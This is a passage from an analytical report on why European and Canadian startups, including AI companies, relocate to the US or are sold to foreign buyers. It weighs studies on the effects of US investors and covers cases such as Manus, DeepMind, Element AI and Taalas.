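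The order came almost four months after the purchase had closed, so Meta had to separate a business it already owned. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. That month, early investors including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund were planning to buy the company back for US$2 billion, according to *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026). In August, Manus said it would operate independently again and delete the data that some users had created since the sale.

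Under the usual legal and business definitions, Manus was a Singapore company when Meta bought it. Chinese authorities still considered themselves entitled to stop an American company from acquiring technology and skills developed in China. Companies whose founders, investors or remaining staff have ties to China may find an order to undo a sale hard to ignore. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls the reversal rare. One case cannot show how Beijing would treat a company that had left many years earlier or a buyer from another country.

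Manus has grown and raised money despite the failed sale. Its yearly revenue, projected from recent sales, rose from US$100 million at the time of the purchase to about US$500 million by June 2026. In October it raised more than US$500 million from investors led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026) says the company reportedly sought a valuation of US$4 billion, about twice what Meta paid, but did not disclose the final valuation. Manus has also considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, which could help it list in Hong Kong, though it will not begin that process before 2027.

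## Do US investors cause companies to move, and does moving help?

A European startup with a US investor in its first venture round is about 10 percentage points more likely to move its headquarters abroad than a similar startup without one. The investor probably causes at least part of that difference. Companies that move to the United States raise much more money afterwards, but findings conflict on whether they do better in other ways. The most careful studies cover Europe and Israel. The Canadian data are counts of where founders are, which are weaker evidence of why companies move.

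### How many companies move

Moves are hard to count because investment databases usually overwrite a company's old address with the new one. *Essays on Finance and Entrepreneurship in a Global Venture Capital Landscape* (Weik, 2023) reports a study, conducted with Ann-Kristin Achleitner and Reiner Braun, of 11,074 startups that began in 17 European countries and first raised venture capital between 2000 and 2014. The three researchers traced moves by hand, using archived websites, news articles and business registers. By 2021, 647 of the startups (5.8%) had moved their headquarters to another country, 558 of them to the United States.

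Two other studies found lower rates. *New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that 3.3% to 4.3% of European startups with venture capital relocated. *The new argonauts* (Shi, Sorenson and Waguespack, 2024) compared 16 copies of a worldwide database downloaded over 20 years and found that 1,078 companies, or 1.4%, had changed country.

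| | Startups covered | Share that moved | Share of movers that went to the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weik | 11,074 in Europe | 5.8% | 86% |
| Domnick and colleagues | Almost 17,000 in Europe | 3.3% to 4.3% | Almost three-quarters |
| Shi and colleagues | About 77,000 worldwide | 1.4% | – |

The choice of countries does not explain the gap between the two European counts. Weik's sample includes the UK, Switzerland, Norway and Russia, but the rate without them is still 5.6%. The counts also differ within the same country. Weik's rates are 4.5% for Spain and 4.8% for Italy, while the Joint Research Centre's rate is 1.9% for each, according to the news outlet Science|Business.

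The difference more likely comes from the years covered and how each team looked for moves. Weik and co-authors also checked companies that the database listed outside Europe, to find any that had started in Europe. A search that begins with companies now listed as European would miss many of these. Weik and co-authors' count may still be too low, because it leaves out startups that never had a European investor.

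The worldwide rate is low partly because many venture-backed companies are American, and US startups are far more likely than others to stay where they are, according to UCLA Anderson Review. If half the companies in the database were American and none of them left, the rate for the rest would be 2.8%. Shi and colleagues also count only moves made after a first funding round. In Weik's data, 17% of movers had left before the year of their first round.

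Estimates are much higher for successful companies. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026) cites estimates that about 10% of the EU's larger startups move abroad, and that nearly 30% of European companies worth more than US$1 billion did so between 2008 and 2021. This does not mean that a promising startup has a 30% chance of leaving. If 6% of all startups move, and movers are about seven times as likely as stayers to reach a value of US$1 billion, movers will make up 30% of the companies that reach it. Movers may do better because they were stronger from the start or because moving helped them grow.

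Movers also make up a larger share of the value than of the companies. Weik estimates their share of the value at 14%. CEFS's *"Venture Capital and the International Relocation of Startups" published in Research Policy*, a notice from the researchers' own institute, gives 17% for the final version of the study. Weik's estimate depends on only 28 movers that listed on a stock market, at an average value of US$978 million, so one listing worth US$5 billion would make up almost a fifth of the movers' total.

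### Where the staff end up

The two European studies seem to contradict each other about jobs. Domnick and colleagues found that 97% of the companies that moved kept operations in their home country, and that only about three-quarters of their chief executives moved too. Weik found that companies that moved had 65% of their staff outside the home country by the time they went public.

Both can be right, because a company with 35 of its 100 employees at home still has operations there. The 97% includes companies that moved most of their staff and companies that set up a Delaware parent without moving anyone.

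The studies also look at different points in a company's life. In Weik's data, the median mover left at age three, while the median age at a stock market listing was 11. A company can hire many people in those eight years. In *An empty shell?*, Szalavetz and Skala (2024) studied 34 startups from Poland, Hungary and Romania that had moved their headquarters on paper but kept their main functions at home. They expect the foreign office to become a real headquarters as such companies grow.

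However, Weik's 65% comes from 26 companies, and companies that list on a stock exchange have usually grown fast. A company that moves but stays small may never hire many Americans.

The number of home-country jobs also depends on company size. At listing, movers had 367 employees on average and stayers had 217. Multiplying those averages by each group's average share of staff at home gives roughly 130 home-country jobs for a mover and 200 for a stayer. This is weak evidence that moving reduces jobs at home, because the difference in total staff could be due to chance and some of the movers might have failed without US money.

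### Are Canadian founders leaving?

Leaders Fund, a Toronto venture firm, studied 2,932 Canadian-led startups and found that the share based in Canada fell from about 70% to 32% in the youngest group. The decline reflects companies that were never in Canada as well as companies that left, though people often treat it as a measure of companies leaving. For example, if a Canadian engineer at Google in California starts a company there, the share falls even though no company has moved.

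The result therefore depends heavily on which companies count as Canadian-led. A founder who was born in Toronto and left at ten has a different connection to Canada from one who recently finished a degree at Waterloo. A definition based on birth or schooling might leave out an immigrant who settled in Montreal five years ago, even though their company is in Canada. A definition that includes more Canadians living abroad will lower the share even if founders behave the same way.

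Canada's share of the youngest group may also be understated. Startups are counted only once they have raised their first million dollars, and US-based startups probably reach that point sooner. Suppose Canadians start 120 companies in Canada and 80 in the United States in one year, and all of them eventually raise the million. If 20% of the companies in Canada and 65% of those in the United States have done so by the time of the study, it will count 24 and 52. Canada's share will appear to be 32%, and will rise to 60% once the rest have raised the money.

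Comparing every group at the same age would remove this distortion. If 32% of the newest companies were in Canada a year after they started, that figure should be compared with the share of older companies that were in Canada at age one, counting only those that had raised a million by then. A real decline is still plausible, since founders have described a strong pull towards San Francisco during the AI boom, but its size is much less certain than the drop from 70% to 32% suggests.

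In 2026, Jesse Rodgers of Barn Ventures compiled a list of Canadian-educated founders that supports the same impression. Such a list helps identify companies that Canada might have kept, but it is less useful for estimating the share of founders who leave, because founders who raise large rounds in San Francisco are easier to find than those who start small companies in Winnipeg. Canadian-educated founders also include foreign students who may never have planned to stay.

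### Do investors cause moves or choose likely movers?

In Weik's data, 17% of startups with a US investor in the first round moved, compared with 5% of those without one. Part of this difference may be a selection effect. For example, a Berlin founder's original plan to sell software to American hospitals could attract a California fund and also lead the company to move, with or without the fund's investment.

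To separate the two explanations, Weik and co-authors first matched startups that had US investors with similar startups that did not. The matches came from the same country, industry and period, and were alike in first-round size, age, stage, number of investors, revenue, patents, US trademarks and whether a founder had started a company before. The researchers found matches for 568 of the 1,030 startups with a US investor. Among the matched startups, having a US investor raised the chance of moving by 11 percentage points, almost as much as in the raw figures.

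Matching can only account for differences that appear in the data. The Berlin founder's plan might show up as a US trademark application, but a founder whose spouse has taken a job in Boston would look the same as one with no reason to leave.

A second method uses panel data to compare each startup with itself from year to year. This removes the influence of anything about the company that stays the same, such as a founder's long-standing ties to Boston. Startups were 2.7 percentage points more likely to move in the year a US investor joined than in the year before, and 1.5 points more likely in the year after. The effect then faded. The researchers found no clear rise in moves in the years before the investment, which they see as evidence against the idea that companies move first and find US investors later.

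Their own table of dates makes that less certain. Of the 647 movers, 340 had a US investor at some point. Of those, 145 moved before the year their first US investor joined, 98 in the same year and 97 later. The other 307 had no recorded US investor. So only 195 movers, or 30%, had a US investor by the year they moved.

Some of the 145 early movers may still have left because of US investors. A fund might have promised to invest once the company moved, or the founders might have expected to raise money more easily in California. The same-year moves are also hard to interpret. A founder who decides in March to concentrate on American customers might raise money from a US fund and move to New York by December, and comparing the company before and after would not show which decision came first.

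### A third test, using the local supply of US money

The third method uses an instrumental variable, which changes a startup's chance of getting a US investor and affects its chance of moving only through that. Weik and co-authors used the share of other startups' funding rounds in the same country and year that included a US investor. A founder who raises money in Dublin in a year when American funds are active there is more likely to get a US investor, regardless of the founder's own plans.

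When that local share was 10 percentage points higher, a startup's chance of having a US investor was 6.45 points higher, and its chance of moving was 1.31 points higher. If the additional US investors caused all the additional moves, having a US investor raises a startup's chance of moving by 1.31 divided by 6.45, or about 20 percentage points.

| Comparison | Increase in the chance of moving with a US investor |
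|---|---|
| Raw difference | 12 points |
| Adjusted for the startup's characteristics | 10 points |
| Matched startups | 11 points |
| Instrumental variable | 20 points |

The last figure is too high to be the average effect on startups with US investors, since only 17% of them moved for any reason. It could be correct for a smaller group of startups whose choice of investor depended on local supply. Its 95% confidence interval is also wide, from about 1 to 40 points.

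The method may also pick up other influences. American funds active in Dublin can invest in a company's second round after an Irish fund has led the first. They can also bring advisers who tell every founder in the city to set up in the United States. Either way, startups without a US investor in their first round would move more often, and the calculation would wrongly count those moves as an effect of first-round investors.

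The best-supported estimate is an effect of about 10 percentage points, and Weik thinks even that is probably an upper limit. At that size, roughly one in ten first-round investments by US funds leads to a move that would not otherwise have happened. That is about 100 moves among the 1,030 startups with such investors, or 16% of all moves in the study. US investors in later rounds, and the hope of attracting them, must have caused some of the rest.

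Domnick and colleagues found that startups without venture capital moved at a rate of only 0.3% to 0.5%, about a tenth of the rate for venture-backed ones. This difference does not show whether investors cause companies to move, because venture funds choose companies that could grow very large, and such companies have more reason to go abroad whoever funds them.

Investors may also affect where founders and chief executives work. In another of Weik's essays with the same co-authors, 7% of those with only domestic investors were working mainly abroad a year after their company's last funding round, compared with 17% of those with a US investor. The researchers attribute part of the difference to the investors themselves, who also make a sale to a foreign buyer more likely.

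### Why companies move towards their investors

Startups in the study tended to move to where their investors were. A California investor in the first round raised the chance of a move to California by 21 percentage points but did not make a move to New York or Massachusetts more likely. New York investors raised the chance of a move to New York by 9 points.

Weik and co-authors conclude that investors want companies nearby in order to help them. They reject tax and legal explanations because they expected companies moving for those reasons to go to business-friendly states such as Delaware. That test is weak, because a company can be a Delaware corporation without having its headquarters there. A startup that moves to San Francisco may well have reincorporated in Delaware at the same time, partly to satisfy the investor who wanted it nearby.

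There is better evidence that companies move to raise more money. A US investor increased the chance of moving by 17 percentage points for startups with no revenue and by 7 points for those with revenue, which depend less on the next funding round. The effect was also smaller in countries with more venture capital relative to the size of their economies. A difference about as large as the one between Ireland and the UK in 2013 reduced the effect by 3.8 points.

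If companies were moving to find customers, US investors should have had a greater effect in small countries than in large ones, but the researchers did not find this. They note that every European market is small compared with the American one, so customers could still be a reason to move.

Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from worldwide data. Companies moved to places with more investors, and the best predictor of a company's destination was where its existing investors had connections. Movers then raised most of their additional money from investors in the new country. Shi and colleagues found more movement in both directions than Weik did, since the countries that many startups entered were also ones that many left.

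### What happens to companies that move

Weik also compared 555 European startups that moved to the United States with 10,511 that did not. The amounts in the table are averages in 2012 US dollars.

| | Did not move to the US | Moved to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Venture capital raised within six years of first funding | US$11.9 million | US$24.3 million |
| Patents after six years | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Revenue in the sixth year | US$23.5 million | US$18.0 million |
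| Loss in the sixth year | US$1.4 million | US$4.3 million |
| Listed on a stock market by 2021 | 5% | 4% |
| Listed, or sold for more than twice the venture capital raised | 11% | 15% |

Companies that moved and those that didn't had both started with first rounds of just under US$6 million. After adjusting for the companies' characteristics at that stage, movers still raised 86% more in later funding. The differences in revenue and listings could be due to chance, as could the difference in successful exits after the same adjustment.

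Weik does not claim that moving caused all of these differences, because stronger companies are more likely to move. Weik argues that a simple comparison should therefore overstate the benefits of moving, so if it still shows no gain in revenue or exits, moving probably did little for either. Weik concludes that Europe's main weakness is its supply of venture capital, and that limited access to customers and acquirers holds its startups back very little.

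The conclusion about revenue is the less secure of the two. Weik had revenue figures for only about 28% of companies in the sixth year, and private companies in the United States do not have to publish accounts. Weik expects the missing figures to make movers look better, because movers with figures are more often companies that later went public. But movers could also look worse if their figures come from the accounts of the old European business, which may leave out sales by the new American parent.

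Movers that listed or sold well were worth 2.4 times as much at that point as comparable companies that stayed. Much of this difference reflects the extra money movers raised. Among companies that had raised similar amounts, movers were worth about 1.4 times as much. Founders may not have gained in proportion, because the extra funding usually dilutes their shares. Movers also took longer to list, at an average age of 11.2 years compared with 8.6 for stayers.

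Conti and Guzman studied Israeli startups founded between 1990 and 2014 and found that companies that moved to the United States raised more money and sold for higher prices, but did not produce more patents. According to Weik's summary of their work, the companies that moved were also more likely to find a buyer and to register trademarks.

| After a move to the US | Israeli startups (Conti and Guzman) | European startups (Weik) |
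|---|---|---|
| Funding | More | More |
| Patents | No more | Slightly more, about half of it linked to extra funding |
| Chance of a successful exit | More likely to be acquired | No clear difference |
| Value at exit | Higher | Higher |

The studies agree on funding and value at exit but differ on the chance of an exit, perhaps because the companies' circumstances differed. Israel's home market is tiny, so an Israeli company has more to gain than a German or French one from being near American customers and buyers. Weik also suggests that the European companies had less to gain from moving because they were more recent on average, and Europe's startup industry had matured by then.

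Simple comparisons between companies that moved and those that stayed show larger differences. *The new argonauts* found that companies that changed country raised more than those that stayed, with averages of US$60 million and US$20 million according to a summary on a business blog, *Startups Suffer From A Lack Of International Strategy*. Companies that moved were also 67% more likely to have a successful exit and 3.5 times as likely to reach a value of US$1 billion. Like Garry Tan's valuation figures for Y Combinator companies, these numbers may reflect a selection effect.

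### What founders say about moving

The European Investment Bank commissioned interviews with founders and executives of companies that had moved out of the EU. The researchers contacted 440 companies, interviewed people at 91 and used 71 of the interviews. Fifty-five of the 71 companies had gone to the United States and 13 to the UK. The sample also includes some founders from the EU who had set up their companies abroad from the start.

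The reasons founders gave most often were access to customers and funding. They described the United States as one large market where companies are willing to try new technology early and pay high prices for it. They said that in the EU they had to deal with different languages and rules in each country. Some also complained about strict employment law and the EU's AI Act, which they thought slowed experiments.

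Only 11 interviewees said investors had explicitly asked for the move. Others knew that US investors preferred American companies, or expected a future investor to insist. The bank nonetheless calls this preference the most significant immediate trigger. These expectations help explain why so many companies in Weik's data moved before they had a US investor. A founder who expects the request may prefer to flip early, when it costs least.

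None of the companies had moved completely. They typically set up a US holding company and hired salespeople there, and one or more founders spent time there meeting investors and customers. The engineers stayed in Europe, where founders considered them highly skilled and cheaper to employ. In a few cases the US company was little more than a shell that made the business look American. The bank counts these partial moves as relocations, whereas Weik required evidence that the main executive office had moved.

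Founders also reported that moving had brought them more customers and revenue, but in Weik's data movers' revenue was no higher than stayers' after six years. American sales may have replaced European ones that the companies would otherwise have pursued. The gains may also take more than six years to appear, since movers' average revenue overtakes stayers' in the ninth year of Weik's data. Finally, the interviews may overstate the benefits, because founders whose companies failed after moving are harder to find and less likely to agree to talk.

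Interviews with founders who moved their companies cannot show which of their reasons made the difference. Founders who stayed in Lyon or Tallinn may also dislike European rules and want American customers. If so, those reasons do not explain why some companies moved and others stayed. Founders may also prefer to say they moved for customers, even if they moved because an investor told them to.

### Do these results apply to AI companies?

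Weik's study covers companies that raised their first venture capital between 2000 and 2014, before the current AI boom, and it does not separate AI companies from other software companies. Because US investors had more than twice the effect on startups without revenue, they may also matter more to companies that develop AI models, which often need large sums before they have many customers. A company that builds an application on someone else's model can often start charging within months, so it may have less reason to follow its investors to the US.

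Foreign money has also become more important. In Weik's sample, 26% of startups had a foreign investor in the first round. *Trends in cross-border venture capital investments in Germany and Europe* (Viete and Oschwald, 2025) reports that about 60% of the money European startups raised between 2020 and 2024 came from outside their own country. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second is a share of money in rounds of every size, but a typical founder today probably deals with foreign investors more often than the founders in Weik's sample did.

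Other changes since 2014 make it easier for companies to stay in their home countries. Mistral has raised billions of dollars as a Paris company, and the Canadian government's investment in Cohere depends on the company staying in Canada. Well-known US funds such as Sequoia Capital announced plans in 2020 to open European offices, which could reduce their need to bring companies to California. These examples involve leading companies and investors, however, and a startup with five employees cannot expect a similar offer from a government.

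The benefits of moving may have changed too. If the main benefit is more money, that benefit has probably grown with the gap between US and foreign AI funding. Weik's finding that revenue did not rise for years is less likely to hold for AI companies, because some, like Manus, grow far faster than the startups in the study.

The European results are harder to apply to Canada. Canadian founders share a language and time zones with many of their American customers, so they can sell to those customers without moving. This closeness also makes moving easier, and a founder in San Francisco can be back in Toronto the same day.

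In Weik's data, 73% of the companies that moved had done so by the end of the third year after their first funding round. Most AI startups that first raised money in 2022 or 2023 have reached that point, so researchers who searched these startups' old websites and registration records now would find most of the ones that will ever move.

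## Who buys AI companies

Foreign companies bought just over half of the venture-backed European startups sold by the end of 2019, and American companies alone bought almost a quarter. These figures come from a study by Braun, Weik and Achleitner of startups that first raised venture capital between 2000 and 2013. Nobody appears to publish a similar count for AI companies alone. When a foreign company buys a startup, control usually moves abroad, but many of the engineers stay.

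### Why so many buyers are American

Large companies can often pay more for a startup because they can sell its product to more customers. Suppose Harbord's insurance software would earn its buyer an extra C$10,000 in profit a year from each insurer that uses it. A Canadian software company with 300 insurers as customers would gain C$3 million a year, and an American one with 3,000 would gain C$30 million. Harbord's C$500 million price equals about 17 years of extra profit for the American company and 167 years for the Canadian one.

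The largest US technology companies also have a lot of cash and very valuable shares. A company worth US$1 trillion could buy Harbord entirely with new shares and increase its share count by less than 0.04%, compared with 10% for a company worth C$5 billion. Nvidia became the first listed company worth US$4 trillion in July 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

The US stock market has also been more open to new technology companies. CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI, raised US$1.5 billion in its March 2025 listing, the largest by a US technology company since 2021. In Canada, no venture-backed company had listed since 2021, according to a mid-2026 CPE Analytics report described in Wealth Professional. A company that can list has less need to accept a low takeover offer. Once listed, it can use its own shares to buy other companies, so a country with few listings also produces few new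 buyers.

Some buyers of AI companies are Canadian. *Clio acquires Page to support push into proactive legal intelligence* (Scott, 2026) reports that Clio, a legal software company based in Burnaby, British Columbia, bought Page, an Ontario company whose AI software monitors new laws and regulations. *Cohere to acquire Czech AI cybersecurity firm Aisle* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Cohere agreed to buy Aisle, which uses AI for cybersecurity, and plans to open an office in Prague. Cohere is not publicly listed, so private companies with enough investor backing can also be buyers.

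### What the exit figures leave out

AI acquisitions worldwide were worth US$214.4 billion in 2025, up from US$92.2 billion in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. That total does not show where the buyers and sellers were.

Canada's 29 venture-backed exits in 2025 were worth a total of C$358 million, according to CVCA data that McIntyre reports. The figure covers all industries and may omit sales with undisclosed prices. If it is complete, the average exit was worth about C$12 million, less than the average Canadian funding round that year.

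One sale can greatly change the total annual value of Canadian exits. In November 2026 the US chipmaker AMD completed its purchase of Taalas, a Toronto company that designs AI chips, for up to US$2.9 billion, or about C$4.1 billion. The maximum price is more than 11 times the value of all Canadian exits recorded in 2025.

The sources also disagree about 2026. CPE Analytics lists the sale of the Canadian drug developer 35Pharma to the British company GSK in the first half of the year for US$950 million (about C$1.3 billion). CVCA's total for the first nine months was C$744 million, so it cannot include the full price. CVCA may not have classified 35Pharma as venture-backed, or may have counted only part of the price.

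The European study has better information on where buyers were based, although it covers all industries. Of 3,352 acquisitions, 1,644 were by buyers from the startup's own country, 765 by American buyers and 943 by buyers from elsewhere. The study counts buyers whose location could not be found as domestic, so the true foreign share may be higher.

American exits were also larger. Purchases by US companies and listings on US exchanges made up 21% of all exits but 35% of the total known value, or about US$132 billion. Values were available for only 1,535 of the 3,890 exits, and were probably missing most often for small sales.

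### Hiring the staff without buying the company

Some deals have much the same effect as an acquisition but may not count as one. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a US company that makes AI coding tools, and agreed to pay US$2.4 billion to license some of its technology. Windsurf remained a separate company and could still license the technology to others. In such a deal, the startup can pass the licence fee on to its shareholders, so investors may get cash even though nobody has bought their shares.

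In December 2025, Nvidia paid about US$20 billion for the assets of Groq, another US chip company, according to the Korean news report *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격* (권, 2026). That sum equals 9% of Stanford HAI's total for AI acquisitions in 2025, so how a database counts a few such deals can noticeably change its total.

In a similar deal in Toronto, AMD agreed in 2025 to take on the team behind Untether AI, which was developing chips for running AI models (Scott, 2026, *US chip giant AMD to acquire Taalas*). A count of company sales could miss this deal, even though Canada lost an independent chip developer.

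### Do foreign investors lead to foreign sales?

Companies with foreign investors were more than twice as likely to have a foreign exit, meaning a sale to a foreign buyer or a listing on a foreign exchange. The table shows outcomes by the end of 2019 for the 11,386 startups in the European study. Startups in the last column are also included in the column before it.

| | Only domestic investors | At least one foreign investor | At least one US investor |
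|---|---|---|---|
| Any exit | 29.4% | 43.9% | 47.5% |
| Domestic exit | 17.9% | 19.4% | 19.7% |
| Foreign exit | 11.5% | 24.6% | 27.8% |
| US exit | 5.1% | 11.2% | 14.9% |

Companies with foreign investors also had a slightly higher rate of domestic exits. If foreign investors had only diverted companies from domestic buyers to foreign ones, that rate should have been lower.

Part of the difference arises because foreign investors chose stronger companies. The median valuation before a round was US$12.7 million when a foreign investor took part and US$4.2 million when none did. After adjustment for the startup's total funding, patents, investors and other characteristics, having a foreign investor raised the estimated chance of a foreign exit by 6.8 percentage points.

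Foreign investors might also have picked companies that already planned to sell abroad. To account for this, the researchers used an instrumental variable, the amount of money flowing into foreign buyout funds while each startup was raising venture capital. Most of this money went to US funds. Buyout funds buy control of established businesses and rarely invest in startups. But pension funds and other institutions often set one budget for all private equity, which covers buyout and venture funds. When that budget grows, American venture funds also get more money and invest some of it in Europe.

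From 2003 to 2006, the amount US buyout funds raised each year rose from about US$60 billion to US$200 billion, and the share of European startups with a US venture investor rose from about 8% to 15%. European founders have no influence over how much US buyout funds raise.

When 2.7 times as much money flowed into foreign buyout funds, a startup was 11.3 percentage points more likely to have a foreign investor and 3.0 points more likely to have a foreign exit. If the extra investors caused all the extra exits, having a foreign investor raises the chance of a foreign exit by 3.0 divided by 11.3, or about 27 points. Sales to foreign companies account for an estimated 25 of those points. The researchers found a similar effect of US investors on sales to US buyers, and no clear effect on domestic exits.

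The 27-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 9 to 44 points. Like the instrumental variable estimate for relocation, it is too high to be the average effect, because only 24.6% of companies with foreign investors had a foreign exit for any reason.

The calculation assumes that buyout money affects where startups are sold only by bringing foreign venture investors to Europe, which could be wrong. Buyout funds own technology companies that buy startups, so more buyout money could lead directly to more foreign purchases. Institutions also tend to put more into buyout funds when credit is cheap and share prices are high, and those same conditions make it easier for American corporations to buy companies.

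The researchers tested the assumption by looking at buyout money in the two years after each startup's last funding round, when it could no longer affect who had invested. As they had hoped, they found no link between this later money and foreign exits. But they needed to rule out an effect of 3 points, and the test was too imprecise to do so. Its results are compatible with anything from a 6-point fall in foreign exits to a 5-point rise.

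Another weakness is that the researchers could not adjust for each year separately, because startups that raised money in the same year faced almost the same flow of buyout money. They divided 2000 to 2013 into three periods instead, so anything else that changed within a period could have influenced the result.

Foreign investors probably make a sale to a foreign buyer more likely, since they know buyers and bankers in their own countries, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The adjusted figure of 6.8 points may be too low because it compares companies with similar total funding, and foreign investors may help a company reach a foreign buyer partly by helping it raise more money.

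The researchers also conclude that more domestic venture capital would reduce foreign sales. Their instrument measures changes in the supply of foreign money, so it did not test this. In their data, startups that raised money when domestic funding was plentiful had fewer foreign exits, but also fewer domestic ones.

### Do founders leave too?

The same study followed about 10,000 founders and early chief executives. Six years after their company's last funding round or exit, 19.7% of those with foreign investors worked mainly abroad, compared with 8.7% of those with only domestic investors.

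The evidence that investors caused these moves is weaker than the evidence on sales. Using buyout money as the instrument, the researchers estimated that a foreign investor raised a founder's chance of working abroad after one year by 16 percentage points. Their estimates for three and six years were 9 and 10 points, but both could be due to chance, as could all three estimates of US investors' effect on moves to the United States. The researchers attribute this to the small number of founders who emigrated, which is reasonable, but their claim of a lasting effect rests mainly on the simpler comparisons.

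Some founders probably follow their company to its new owner. Accounting for foreign exits lowered the one-year estimate from 16 points to 10. Buyers often make part of the price depend on later results (an earn-out), which gives founders a reason to stay for two or three years.

Founders who leave may also start their next company abroad. Among those working abroad a year after their last round or exit, 18% founded another venture-backed startup, compared with 11% of those still at home. The founders who left had raised more money for their earlier companies, so they may have been more likely to start again wherever they lived.

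### Five sales and what happened afterwards

The prices for DeepMind and Element AI come from press reports.

| | Buyer | Year of deal | Price | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, London | Google | 2014 | About US$650 million | Headquarters and main laboratory |
| Maluuba, Waterloo and Montreal | Microsoft | 2017 | Undisclosed | Montreal laboratory |
| Layer 6, Toronto | Toronto-Dominion Bank | 2018 | Undisclosed | Research team |
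| Element AI, Montreal | ServiceNow (US) | 2020 | About US$230 million | Research laboratory |
| Taalas, Toronto | AMD (US) | 2026 | Up to about US$2.9 billion | Too early to say |

Much of the investors' gain from DeepMind's sale to Google probably left Britain, because the company's early backers included the US venture firm Founders Fund and Horizons Ventures of Hong Kong. The laboratory stayed in London and grew much larger with Google's money. It also trained people who later started companies elsewhere in Europe, including Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral. But Google owns what DeepMind has developed since the sale, and the early shareholders sold before anyone knew how valuable its research would become.

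Microsoft bought Maluuba, which taught computers to understand ordinary language, and turned its Montreal laboratory into a branch of Microsoft Research. Maluuba's backers included Samsung's venture arm. Its co-founders have since started Skyfall AI, which aims to build AI that can run a company, according to Nichols (2026), in *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada*.

Layer 6, which made AI software for predicting what customers want, is the only one of the five companies with a Canadian buyer. TD Bank bought it and kept the team in Toronto. Two of its founders, Jordan Jacobs and Tomi Poutanen, also started Radical Ventures, a Toronto fund that invested early in Cohere.

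Element AI had raised about US$257 million to build AI software for large companies. Its investors included the Quebec pension manager CDPQ, the Quebec government, Microsoft and Nvidia. The sale to ServiceNow brought in less than Element AI had raised. If all of the investors' shares had carried the usual right to be repaid first, the founders and employees would have received nothing for their common shares. ServiceNow kept many of the researchers but wound down most of Element AI's business with outside customers. The laboratory stayed open, but Montreal lost the independent AI company that the public investors had hoped to create.

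Taalas designs chips with a particular AI model built into their circuits, which makes them faster and cheaper to run but less flexible than ordinary AI chips. It raised US$219 million in three rounds, including US$169 million in February 2026, according to ServerNews' *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-ускорителей Taalas* (2026). AMD is paying for Taalas in cash and shares, and up to US$1.4 billion of the price is conditional, according to 박 (2026) in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*, based on AMD's quarterly filing. Even without the conditional part, the price is almost seven times what Taalas had raised.

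Scott names two early investors, Quiet Capital and Pierre Lamond, both from the United States. If the later investors were mostly foreign too, the Canadians who gained most were the founders and staff.

Taalas also shows how one sale can lead to new companies. AMD has had a large operation near Toronto since 2006, when it bought the graphics chip company ATI Technologies. Taalas's three founders worked for AMD and then helped lead Tenstorrent, an AI chip company that began in Toronto and is now based in California. They started Taalas in Toronto in 2023 and sold it to AMD three years later. The engineers' skills stayed in Canada, but ATI, Tenstorrent and Taalas are no longer headquartered there.

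AMD has bought AI companies in Europe as well. In 2024 it paid US$665 million for Silo AI, a Finnish developer of AI models.

### What leaves and what stays

In 2026 the Council of Canadian Innovators (CCI), which lobbies for growing technology companies, published a study of 30 Canadian companies that foreign buyers had acquired. The companies were in industries including software, health care and energy. Twenty of the buyers were American, eight were European and two were from the Asia-Pacific region. McIntyre (2026), in *Takeovers are shifting control of Canadian firms abroad, survey shows*, reports what happened after the sales.

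| After the sale | Share of the 30 companies |
|---|---|
| All senior leadership moved abroad | 93% |
| Substantial operations remained in Canada | 63% |
| Some operations remained in Canada | 30% |
| The company left Canada entirely | 7% |
| Canadian operations grew | 30% |
| Canadian operations grew in some ways and shrank in others | 50% |
| Canadian operations shrank | 13% |

Engineering and product development often stayed, while decisions about that work moved elsewhere. Even if nobody loses a job at first, a chief executive in Texas who later has to cut costs may close the Toronto office rather than the Texas one. Fewer senior managers in Toronto also learn how to run a large company, and Canadian founders say that people with this experience are hard to hire.

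Most of the founders regretted selling abroad but felt they had no choice (Lowey, 2026, *Canadian startup founders regret selling their scaling companies to foreign buyers*). They said they had trouble finding Canadian customers, large funding rounds and experienced staff (Scott, 2026, *Canadian tech firms are selling to foreign buyers*). One founder said the only choices were to complete the sale or shut down (quoted in Research Money, *Canada's structural "scale conversion problem" drives growing companies to foreign buyers*). The foreign sale may have saved jobs at that company.

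The study has no comparison group. Companies that stayed independent or sold to Canadian buyers may also have cut staff, and some may have failed. CCI campaigns for changes in government purchasing, one of the obstacles the study identifies, so it has an interest in the findings.

When a foreign company buys a startup, the sellers pay tax on their gains, but the startup's home country can lose corporate tax in later years. When Harbord sells for C$500 million, its two founders owe about C$42 million in Canadian tax between them. If Harbord had stayed independent and eventually earned C$40 million a year, it would have paid about C$10.6 million a year in corporate tax. A foreign owner might instead pay the Toronto subsidiary for research at cost plus 10%. With annual costs of C$20 million, the subsidiary would make a profit of C$2 million and pay about C$0.5 million in tax. The buyer would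 first have to pay a market price for any software it moved abroad, and Canada could tax that transfer.

How much Canada gains from a sale also depends on who owned the company. Canadian shareholders and funds receive C$400 million of Harbord's price and can put some of it into new startups. Such returns also make it easier for Canadian venture funds to raise money. If American funds had owned most of Harbord, Canada would have received much less from the sale but would still have lost control of the company.

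On this evidence, foreign sales do the least harm when local shareholders own most of the company, the price is high and the buyer has a reason to keep a local laboratory. The case against a sale is stronger when the company could have raised enough money to stay independent. Element AI's shareholders had already invested more than the company sold for, so it would have needed further funding to stay independent.

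### When Canada can stop a sale

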